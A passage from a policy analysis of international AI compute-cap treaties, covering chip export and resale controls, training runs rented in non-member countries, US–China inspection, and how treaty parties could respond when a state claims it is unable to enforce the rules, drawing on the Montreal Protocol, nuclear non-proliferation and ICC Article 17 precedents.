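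In an AI treaty, chips would correspond to the chemicals, and AI services from outsiders to the products. MIRI proposes banning imports of such services, partly because companies outside the treaty could otherwise undercut those that pay to comply. The Montreal negotiators banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, but for products merely made with them, they agreed only to study whether a ban was feasible. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned coolant but can't easily tell what solvent a factory used to clean a circuit board. Similarly, nothing in a finished AI model's file reliably shows where a company trained it.

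The protocol also has a rule for members that say they cannot comply. If a member is unable to stop producing a chemical for its own market "despite having taken all practicable steps", UNEP's *Article 4A* requires it to ban exports of used and recycled supplies of that chemical, except for destruction. This requirement applies without proof of bad faith. An AI treaty could likewise ban chip re-exports by any member that cannot account for its chips. A member that pleaded incapacity would then lose some trade, whether or not the plea was honest.

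### Consent before resale

Nuclear suppliers try to keep some control over what they sell. When the United States supplies reactor fuel or equipment under a cooperation agreement, the receiving government promises not to pass it to another country without American consent. Japan, for example, once needed American approval for each shipment of American-origin spent fuel it sent to Europe for reprocessing. A 1988 agreement gave much of this approval in advance.

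American chip controls require the foreign buyer to seek consent before re-exporting chips. With nuclear material, the receiving government itself promises to seek consent. It breaks that promise if it lets the material leave without consent, so it can't claim, as Singapore does about chips, that it has no duty.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a member to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and to get approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors could watch the transfer, and the sending and receiving governments would agree on the route and confirm receipt. *Non Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes an older model for this notice in the rules on hazardous waste. The exporting state must notify the authorities of the other states concerned in writing, or make the exporter do so. If AI shipments worked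 this way, a transit country could not claim that it was never told what was passing through.

Nuclear fuel moves in a few large, conspicuous shipments, while companies ship AI chips by the million. Case-by-case consent for chips would need serial numbers that customs officers could check quickly, and probably advance approval for routine routes. Smugglers would still lie about their cargo. A requirement to get consent for resale also would not cover a company that keeps the chips where they are and rents them out, unless the supplier's conditions extended to that company's customers.

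### Selling only to countries that accept inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the material. In 1992 the main suppliers agreed to require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities, not just the supplied items. They made an exception in 2008 for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Suppliers can deny goods to almost any country, but they may not want to when the buyer is a large market or a useful partner.

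The draft would presume approval of AI chip sales to members and denial of sales to outsiders. A handful of governments could cut off nearly everyone else because the supply chain is so concentrated. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and that two or three firms dominate the memory AI chips need. China would have to be one of those governments, because it is building its own supply chain.

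Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. MIRI expects stocks in countries outside the agreement to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that takes several years, and a forbidden training run can take weeks.

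A government might also join the treaty to get chips, then supervise them badly and not accept effective inspection. For chipmaking machines, the draft requires the treaty's executive council to consider the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave the treaty. Suppliers could apply similar caution to chips by selling them in batches, each sold only after inspectors find the previous one where it should be.

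### Companies that operate abroad

Some treaties cover what a state's citizens do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to its nationals who take part in banned work anywhere in the world, so a chemist can't escape the ban by taking a job in a country that hasn't joined. But this duty covers people, not companies, and it depends on the home government's willingness to investigate work it may find useful.

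The draft AI agreement requires each member to prevent "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the cap. This plainly covers a company with its offices and staff at home, but it's less clear whether it covers a subsidiary registered abroad. The draft also forbids members to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist banned AI research. Scher and colleagues designed this rule for work split among several countries. In their example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third, and each country must stop the part on its own territory. If the third country isn't a member, it has no such duty.

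MIRI describes the ban on assistance as applying to people and firms even when they work abroad. The draft's text addresses governments, so the ban would bind a firm only if the firm's government wrote it into law and enforced it.

Drafters would also have to decide which companies belong to which state. The Senate bill on remote access, for example, treats a company as foreign if it is located or headquartered in one of the listed countries. A subsidiary headquartered elsewhere might fall outside that definition. A test of who ultimately controls the company would cover more of these subsidiaries, though owners can conceal their control through layers of holding companies.

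### A rented training run, rule by rule

Suppose a company in a member state rents 1,000 H100s in a non-member and trains a model with four times the computation the draft allows. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 such chips would take two years to reach the limit. At that rate, 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days and finish the run in about 47.

The site would be hard to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like the rooftop units on many hospitals and hotels. Electricity records might help, but a utility in a country outside the agreement has no duty to share them.

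The table assumes that the data centre bought its chips before the treaty began.

| Rule | Does it catch the run? |
|---|---|
| A cap on runs in members' territory | No, because the data centre is in a non-member |
| A ban on selling chips to non-members | No, though it stops the operator from replacing its chips |
| Supplier's consent to resale | No, because nobody resells the chips |
| A ban on assisting forbidden research | Only if the project includes research the treaty forbids |
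| A duty to stop companies within a member's jurisdiction | Yes if the company rents the chips itself; open to dispute if a foreign subsidiary does |
| A ban on importing non-members' AI services | Not the run itself, but it could keep the model off other members' markets |

The licensing rule sketched earlier for an AI treaty would not cover this run either, because it requires a company to get a licence at home for runs in another member's territory but not for runs in non-members. Drafters could fix this by requiring a home licence for any large run that a company, or anything it controls, carries out, wherever the chips are.

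With that change, the home government's inability to inspect a building abroad would be a weak excuse for failing to investigate. The company's contracts, payments and engineers are at home, so the government could demand the rental invoices and training logs without anyone's permission.

A company could still escape by moving its headquarters and staff to the non-member before starting. Its former home state's duties would then be hard to apply to it, and the treaty would have to rely on preventing the host country from getting chips.

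### Keeping chips in cooperative countries

Baker and colleagues ask how to get commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI computing, since any of them could misuse it or rent it to a member. They mainly suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states. They also suggest dialogue and, if necessary, pressure such as sanctions. Scher and Thiergart likewise see an advantage in concentrating chips, because fewer governments then have to take part for the treaty to work.

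This is probably the most practical way to deal with countries outside the agreement, but it conflicts with many countries' desire for their own data centres. A violator could also evade it by spreading a training run over small data centres in a few uncooperative countries.

Other proposals pay less attention to rented computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that three would control exports of AI chips, two would make computing providers identify their customers, and one would restrict non-members' access to the cloud. The last is the draft by Scher and colleagues, though calling it a restriction is generous, because its text lets non-members rent monitored chips in member countries and mentions a ban only as a possible extra step.

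Baker and colleagues also suggest using reporting duties to decide who is to blame. A cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do. Suspicion falls on the customer if the host reports the violation, and on both of them if it doesn't. This works best where the treaty requires the host to collect the information.

### How the United States and China would check each other

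Concentrating the chips would leave most of them under the control of the United States and China, the two countries that trust each other least. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse whether monitoring is technically feasible and assume that governments carry it out properly. They leave open how the two countries would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to be present and give written approval before any run above 10²² operations, a hundredth of the cap. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would keep its own intelligence effort. But an inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical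 Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could adopt that rule or deny a vote to the country under suspicion.

Inspecting data centres also differs from checking whether a government enforces its law against companies that avoid detection. To check enforcement, each side would need to see how the other handles tips, licence refusals and prosecutions. The draft's registers could help by letting inspectors compare members' declared chips with manufacturers' sales records. Members would list the chips in their larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the lists every 90 days.

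Inspectors could also use the method of *Global Shell Games*. Posing as customers, they could ask data centres in each country to do a large run without a licence and count how many agreed. The treaty would have to authorise this, or governments would treat it as spying. A high acceptance rate would show that supervision was weak, but not whether this was deliberate. The test would also work in smaller member states, where foreign governments have fewer sources of their own.

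### What third countries could object to

Governments outside the two AI powers have had no binding cap to object to, but the drafts and the dispute over American chip controls suggest what their objections would be.

Third countries could complain that others wrote the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China start as the only members of the executive council, appoint the head of the technical body and can veto its decisions. Other member states may propose amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The threshold for inspection is low. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about a week, so a university in a small member state might have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors before it trained a modest model. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but the two powers could veto those exemptions too. In return, council members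 would pay the treaty's regular budget.

Sovereignty is a more serious objection for outsiders. As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage or bomb facilities that they believe are being used to develop superintelligence, including facilities in countries that never signed. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks, but outsiders would not be bound by that promise. Less drastic measures also cause friction. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, because it rejects attempts by other countries to apply their laws in its territory. A host state could react the same way if a foreign government demanded records from a local subsidiary.

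Seer and Tseng call Malaysia "compute neutral", meaning it gains from hosting both American and Chinese business without joining either camp. A rule that forced it to choose would put at risk an industry that now accounts for a large share of its approved investment. They recommend a partnership in which data centres disclose their suppliers and end clients. However, they write for a think tank funded by Taiwan's government and present the aim as drawing Southeast Asia away from China's influence. A government that values its neutrality might take this as proof that transparency is a means for one side to gain over the other. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy commentary notes that some companies and officials already regard export controls as strategic constraints to work around.

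A treaty supported by both the United States and China would let other countries join without fear of taking sides, though it would strengthen the complaint that two powers were governing everyone else. MIRI proposes offering smaller countries access to shared computing, technical help and relief from monitoring costs, which are a greater burden on small economies. Whether that would be enough depends on how much these countries now earn from customers who want to avoid scrutiny.

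Some governments might accept inspection but refuse to join an agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. Combined with an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's for non-members that comply, this could let other countries buy chips on the same terms as members without endorsing a council they had no part in choosing. A country that also refused this offer would have broken no promise, but members would have a good reason to stop selling it chips.

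## Responding when incapacity may be feigned

Members of an AI agreement can refuse to sell chips to an outsider without judging its motives. A fellow member that says it is unable to comply is harder to deal with, because the right response seems to depend on whether the claim is true. A hypothetical numerical example shows what can go wrong when members base their response entirely on that question.

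Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to a government. If the other parties conclude that the government intended it, they impose penalties that cost the government 40. If they conclude that it lacked the means to prevent the violation, they send it aid worth 2. Intent is so hard to prove that they find it only one time in ten. The expected cost of a deliberate violation is then

0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2,

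which leaves the government ahead by 7.8.

Investigators could get better at proving intent, but they would have to prove it about 29 percent of the time before violating stopped being worthwhile. Raising the penalty instead would mean nearly tripling it, from 40 to 118, and accusers who hesitate to impose 40 on thin evidence would hesitate more to impose 118. Alternatively, the parties could make the government lose 8 from a finding of incapacity instead of gaining 2. The expected cost of a violation would then rise to 11.2, and violating would no longer be worthwhile even if investigators got no better at proving intent. The parties could also make violations less valuable. If inspectors stopped four out of five forbidden training runs before they finished, a violation would be worth only 2 on average, less than the original expected cost.

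Penalizing incapacity also hurts honest governments. Suppose the other parties wrongly find intent in 2 percent of cases where a government really was incapable. Under the original rules, such a government can expect to gain about 1.2, because it nearly always gets the aid. If a finding of incapacity results in a loss of 8, the government can expect to lose about 8.6 over something it could not prevent.

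In-kind help can reduce that loss without rewarding governments that feign incapacity. A government that wants to enforce the cap might value a resident team of inspectors at 6, which would offset most of the 8, while one planning another forbidden run would value the same team at zero or less.

### Protective measures whatever the cause

Parties to an AI agreement could respond to a failure of enforcement without first determining whether it was deliberate, just as a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen after a poisoning without first establishing the cook's intent. Exporters could hold deliveries of advanced chips until a country has accounted for those it already has, and inspectors could keep a data centre switched off until its operator and regulator have shown that they control what runs there.

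*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that national export agencies deny licences to flagged buyers and limit how many chips a buyer can purchase. These measures are meant to deter violations, but a purchase limit would also slow the next violation if the last one was an accident. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most dependable measure once every chip is in a monitored building, because the operator can cut the power from a single point. If the shutdown is only partial, inspectors would have the operator switch off any hardware they could not verify and would keep checking that it stayed off.

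Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, pausing a site with 20,000 chips loses it $960,000 a day, or about $13 million in two weeks. A large country that wanted a military advantage would hardly notice the loss, while a small country with a single big data centre might permanently lose that centre's main customer. The financial loss alone is therefore a weak deterrent for the governments that most need deterring. A pause works mainly by stopping the training run, so it has to come before the company finishes training its model.

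A state feigning incapacity would try to finish the forbidden training run early, or stockpile chips before exporters cut off supply. It might also put hospital records and payment systems in the same building as the run, so that nobody could shut it down without hurting bystanders. To counter this, the rules could require very large training clusters to have their own separate power supply.

The conditions for ending a suspension of deliveries matter a great deal to an honest weak state. If deliveries resume only when the other parties feel reassured, a commercial rival among them can prolong the suspension for years by saying it is still worried. It would be fairer to resume deliveries automatically once the state meets a written list of conditions, such as a complete chip register, working meters and two clean surprise inspections. The treaty's budget could also repay some of the state's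 losses if an investigation clears its government.

### Declarations and deadlines

A government's claim that it cannot enforce an agreement is easier to check if it described its enforcement capacity before any failure occurred. On joining, each party could declare how many inspectors it employs, who receives data centres' power readings, and which official can close a site and under what law. The draft by Scher and colleagues already relies on national authorities to find and secure the chips in their countries, and on international checks that they do so thoroughly and in good faith. International inspectors could compare the declaration with what they later find.

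A government that expected to need an excuse would understate its capacity to supervise chips from the start. The parties could discourage this by letting each country host only as many chips as it says it can supervise. If ten inspectors entitled a country to 50,000 chips and two entitled it to 10,000, a government that had ten but declared two would keep its excuse but give up 40,000 chips. Some understatement would remain, since no government will list what its security service can do.

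An honest poor country would get a smaller data-centre industry under this rule, and could reasonably complain that the rule reserves the business for rich countries. Counting borrowed inspectors towards the country's total would help.

A party that declares itself unable to enforce the agreement should specify whether it lacks staff or legal powers. *Physical and legal inability under Article 17(3) of the Rome Statute* draws a similar distinction between national courts that have collapsed and those that exist but are legally unavailable. A country can't train an engineer in a month, but a willing parliament can often give a regulator the power to close a site. The treaty could set a deadline for each party to pass the necessary laws, after which a lack of legal powers would not excuse a failure to enforce.

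Requests for action need deadlines too. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a government five days to answer concerns about its compliance, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government feigning incapacity would reply late on the fifth day with half the records and a request for clarification. An honest regulator with two engineers might miss the deadline because it could not analyse a month of logs in time. The short deadline should therefore cover tasks that any functioning government can do, such as preserving the logs and admitting inspectors, with more time allowed for analysis.

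### Offers of help as a test

If a government says it has no one who can inspect a data centre, the other parties can offer to inspect the site jointly or to do the whole job on its behalf. A government that lacks inspectors should welcome the offer, so it would need to explain a refusal.

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned similarly in Bleier v. Uruguay, holding that it could treat well-supported allegations as proven when the state alone had the information to settle them and gave no satisfactory answer.

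A refusal of help is stronger evidence of pretence when honest governments rarely refuse. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of pretending, and pretenders refuse help 60 percent of the time. If honest governments refuse 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of pretence to 72 percent. If they refuse 30 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 46 percent. Both figures are well below the 94 percent certainty required for sanctions in one example from Bapat and colleagues' model, but either could justify holding a shipment of chips.

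Even honest governments can have reasons to refuse inspectors. A data centre may also be used for military work, or the inspectors may come from a country that spies on the government. The parties can make a refusal more informative by offering a choice of inspectors from several countries and agreeing in advance on what they may see. If a government turns down every version of this offer, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

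A clever state feigning incapacity would accept the help. It could then delay visas until the training run was over, or show the visitors a compliant site while the forbidden work continued elsewhere. *The principle of complementarity in practice*, a 2003 expert paper written for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, warns that an office that has trained and advised a national investigation may find it awkward to call that investigation a sham later. The experts still thought the risk worth taking. They considered keeping advisers and monitors strictly apart but decided that this might be neither necessary nor affordable. For an AI agreement between rivals, the separation is probably worth paying for, so that nobody has to assess a regulator they trained.

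Better-equipped regulators will not help much if their government wants the violations, as Kokkvoll Tveit (2020) argued using the case of Norway's missed pollution target. Lending inspectors who report to the treaty body is safer than providing equipment and training, because the government can't redirect the inspectors as easily.

Repeated pleas of incapacity should count for less, but it is hard to say how much less. Suppose that an unexplained violation is twice as likely in a given year if the government is pretending. Starting again from 30 percent, the chance of pretence rises to 46 percent after one violation, 63 percent after two and 77 percent after three. But this calculation treats each failure as independent evidence. A shortage of engineers that allowed one forbidden run will probably allow the next, so a second failure adds little evidence, and the poorest countries will have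 the most failures. It would be fairer to start counting once help has arrived and had time to work. Reputation alone is still not a reliable guide, because a pretender could save its one believable plea for the most valuable run.

### Who pays for capacity

The choice of punishment also affects whether rich countries will pay for inspectors. In a game-theoretic model published in 2010, a wealthy donor gives aid in return for a policy that a poor recipient has limited means to carry out. When the policy fails, the donor can't be sure whether the recipient disobeyed or made a mistake. If the donor responds by suspending cooperation, both sides want to increase the recipient's capacity. If the donor can demand compensation instead, it pays for capacity only when cooperation would otherwise be impossible.

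A simple example, not taken from the model, suggests why. Cooperation is worth 5 a year to the donor, and the recipient fails by mistake in one year out of five. If each failure leads to a year's suspension, the donor loses about 1 a year on average. Training that halves the mistakes saves the donor 0.5 a year, so the donor will willingly pay 0.4 for it. But if the recipient must pay 5 in compensation after every failure, the donor loses nothing from mistakes and has no reason to pay for the training.

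Under an AI agreement, pausing chip deliveries would resemble suspension. The exporting country loses sales while it waits, which gives it a reason to fund the inspectors who would allow trade to resume. Fines paid to the complaining states would weaken this incentive, and a poor government might be unable to pay them. The model therefore supports suspension for reasons unrelated to detecting feigned incapacity.

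The argument is weaker when the parties respond to a violation by suspending the cap itself. If one country exceeds the cap and another lets its own companies do the same, two models break the limit instead of one. Parties that fear the models themselves, and not just a rival's lead, would do better to suspend trade and keep the cap.

### Written criteria for "unwilling" and "unable"

The ICC, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has had to decide whether governments are unwilling or unable to act. Under *Rome Statute Art. 17*, it must leave a case to a country that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that country is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

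The article lists what the judges must consider. The table sets its criteria beside possible equivalents for a training cap.

| Article 17 | Possible equivalent for a training cap |
|---|---|
| Unwilling: the authorities acted to shield the suspect | An official warned the company of an inspection or closed an inquiry without a reason |
| Unwilling: unjustified delay that does not fit an intent to bring the suspect to justice | The regulator took much longer than it had in similar cases |
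| Unwilling: proceedings that are not independent or impartial and do not fit such an intent | The agency in charge of the inquiry also uses the company's models |
| Unable: the justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so the state cannot get the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise cannot proceed | The regulator has no engineers, no legal power to enter the site or no physical control over it |

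The ICC's experts add indicators that a treaty body could borrow. They ask whether officials knew of crimes for years but began to investigate only when the Court did, and whether investigators suffered for being diligent. They would also compare any delay with what is normal in that country for cases of similar complexity. They treat unusual haste as a warning sign too, because a government can rush an investigation to whitewash a suspect. They warn against inferring bad faith from an acquittal alone. A treaty body should likewise judge a regulator by how it handled a case rather than by whether it imposed a fine.

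Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court may take over a case whether it finds a government unwilling or unable to act, so a government gains nothing there by passing off unwillingness as inability. If no country has opened an investigation, the Court doesn't need to ask why.

The ICC applied these criteria to Libya after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. The Court wanted to try his son, Saif Al-Islam, but Libya said it would do so itself. The ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013) found that Libya was unable to try him. A militia in Zintan had held him since November 2011. The judges had "no doubt" that the government was doing everything it could to get him, but it had made no concrete progress, and Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while the authorities knew where he was. The government also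 could not protect witnesses adequately, and attempts to find him a lawyer had apparently failed. The judges added that Libya had not shown that it was investigating the same conduct as the Court.

The same government won the case of Abdullah Al-Senussi, Gaddafi's former intelligence chief. According to the ICC's *Al-Senussi case* (2014), the judges found Libya willing and able to prosecute him, and the appeal judges unanimously agreed. The rulings in the two cases came less than five months apart. A finding of incapacity can therefore apply to one task without covering the whole state. Under an AI agreement, a government might be able to close a licensed data centre in the capital but unable to reach one in a province that a militia controls.

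After finding Libya unable to try Gaddafi, the ICC judges did not consider whether it was willing. The ICC's experts had expected inability to be easier to show than unwillingness, because the evidence is easier to get, nobody has to infer hidden motives, and the finding does not accuse anyone of deception. Relying on inability alone does no harm under Article 17, since either finding lets the court take the case. But if a treaty punished unwilling states and sent aid to unable ones, the same practice would keep findings of intent rare and give states a reason to feign incapacity.

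The ruling also reminded Libya of its duty to surrender Gaddafi, but the government could not hand over a man it did not hold. In July 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced him to death while the militia still refused to give him up, according to the Coalition for the ICC's page *Saif al-Islam Gaddafi*. The ICC's *Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi case* shows that he was still not in the Court's custody when its appeal judges confirmed in March 2020 that it could try him. The Court's remedy depended on the capacity it had found Libya lacked. An AI agreement should assign the protective step to a party that can carry it out, so exporters should withhold future chip shipments rather than rely on a regulator to seize chips already delivered when it lacks the power to do so.

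An agreement also has to assign the burden of proof. The ICC's experts would first require the accuser to show, on the balance of probabilities, that national proceedings are a sham. The burden could shift to the state if only the state has good access to the evidence and it refuses to share it. In a later appeal by the Philippines, the ICC held that a government asking the Court to defer to it must show that its own investigations are advancing. The treaty duties sketched earlier already make a host government show that it carried out the required checks. Once it has, the burden could shift to its accusers to show that the checks were fake.

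The experts also insisted that a comparative lack of resources does not make a country's proceedings a sham. Many governments had demanded this when negotiating the statute. Poor countries asked to sign an AI agreement would probably want it to say the same.

The law on the use of force shows what happens without written criteria. Some governments claim a right to attack armed groups in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. As in Article 17, either condition is enough. In *Unwilling or Unable*, Deeks (2012) found virtually no discussion among states or scholars of what the test required, and thought this undercut its legitimacy. Blum and Goldberg (2022) explain in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* that opponents deny the test has any place in existing international law. Because the attacking state applies the test itself, a weak country has little protection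 against a neighbour that has already decided to attack.

### Graduated responses to unclear evidence

Most evidence about a suspected training run will be less clear than evidence that a militia is holding a prisoner. A whistleblower may have heard something, or a power meter may show an odd pattern that has a legitimate explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to such findings.

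Inspectors would first ask for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If the answers did not satisfy them, they would concentrate on the doubtful site or company, perhaps by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency responds to some unclear findings at nuclear facilities by recounting all the material. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

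After that, the inspectors could ask to see more than the rules normally allow. An automated check that usually reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" could give more detail. People could then review the company's declarations, with the company's own employees going first. In the most intrusive step, foreign inspectors would read the company's code, which would end confidentiality altogether.

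In extreme cases they could demand a precautionary pause of some or all of the country's AI data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out a continuing violation only at declared sites, because a hidden data centre would keep running.

The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant for a government whose many small, ambiguous violations add up to a large one. In the example where the penalty for a deliberate violation is 40, the parties might impose 12 if they were 30 percent sure the violation was deliberate, which is more than the 10 the violation was worth. A court would find this strange, since the parties would sometimes penalize an innocent government on suspicion. A reversible penalty, such as a delayed delivery of chips, would be easier to defend.

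Working through these steps in order could take too long. The rented run described earlier, on 1,000 H100s, would take about 47 days. Suppose a tip arrives on day 20. If clarification takes 10 days and the two stages of investigation take 14 days each, the inspectors would not be ready to demand a pause until day 58, eleven days after the run ends.

For large suspected runs, it would be better to pause the run first, ask questions during the pause, and lift it as the answers come in. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 1,000 chips costs $48,000 a day, which a treaty fund could afford to repay after a false alarm. Competitors might send in false tips to shut each other down. Inspectors could guard against this by also requiring a physical sign, such as power readings that do not match the operator's declared work.

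### When a major AI power pleads incapacity

The United States or China could claim that a specific obstacle had prevented enforcement, though hardly that it had no engineers. An American president might say that a court had blocked the regulator or that Congress had refused to fund it. The Chinese government might say that a provincial government had protected a company. Such claims can be true, and the Libyan cases show that a generally capable government may still fail at a particular task.

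Several scholars doubt that threats would achieve much against a country that may be feigning incapacity. In Bapat and colleagues' model, sanctioning a sufficiently valuable partner hurts the sanctioning state more than it helps, and Chayes and Chayes saw little place for punishment in treaties generally. Others argue that enforcement is harmful, because the prospect of it discourages states from joining and turns members into adversaries. If they are right, an agreement can rely only on openness and persuasion.

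*The Closing Window* (2026) is more hopeful, although it agrees that restraint probably requires credible deterrence. It argues that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limits. The United States and China are the main developers of AI and the dominant powers, so each could bring its allies along. This is plausible when they sign, but less convincing three years later, when one government has a powerful new model and the other has to decide whether challenging a doubtful excuse is worth a crisis.

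Some responses would remain credible because the responding country would lose little by carrying them out. One is to offer joint supervision. If Washington says that it can't control a company, Beijing can propose that a mixed team of inspectors do it, and accept the same team at one of its own companies. Even an honest government would have security concerns about this, but refusing to discuss any version of it would make Washington's claim of incapacity less believable.

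Other countries could also act against the company instead of the state. They could refuse to buy its AI services, deny it data-centre space abroad and stop their own laboratories from working with its staff. This costs less than sanctions on an entire economy. It also puts a government that is feigning incapacity in an awkward position, because it has little apparent reason to defend a company it claims it can't control. If it retaliates on the company's behalf, that is some evidence that the project was the government's own.

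Withholding chips is a less balanced response because the United States and its allies could withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, but China has no comparable leverage over American chip supplies. Such restrictions would also take longer to hurt China as its own production grew. Neither country needs new chips to finish a training run on those it already has.

Either side can always suspend its own compliance without anyone's authorisation, and a government whose companies are eager to build larger models might find this easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, while alleging that the United States was not complying. A threat to suspend compliance is believable because the country making it may want to leave anyway,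 but such a country could also use an ambiguous violation as a pretext.

A limited version would let the injured country carry out one training run of the same size under inspection. If most of the violation's value lay in getting ahead of a rival, this would remove most of the gain without ending the agreement or requiring anyone to prove intent. It would suit two governments that mainly fear each other, but would be a poor remedy if they had signed because they thought any model of that size might escape human control.

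*The Closing Window* also raises the possibility of disrupting AI development by military force in extreme cases. That threat might be believable against a smaller country, but few governments would make it against a nuclear power that says it is trying to control its own company, and the company would have reason to doubt any that did. None of the milder responses can take back a model that a company has already copied, so for the United States and China it matters most that inspectors are in the largest data centres before a run begins.
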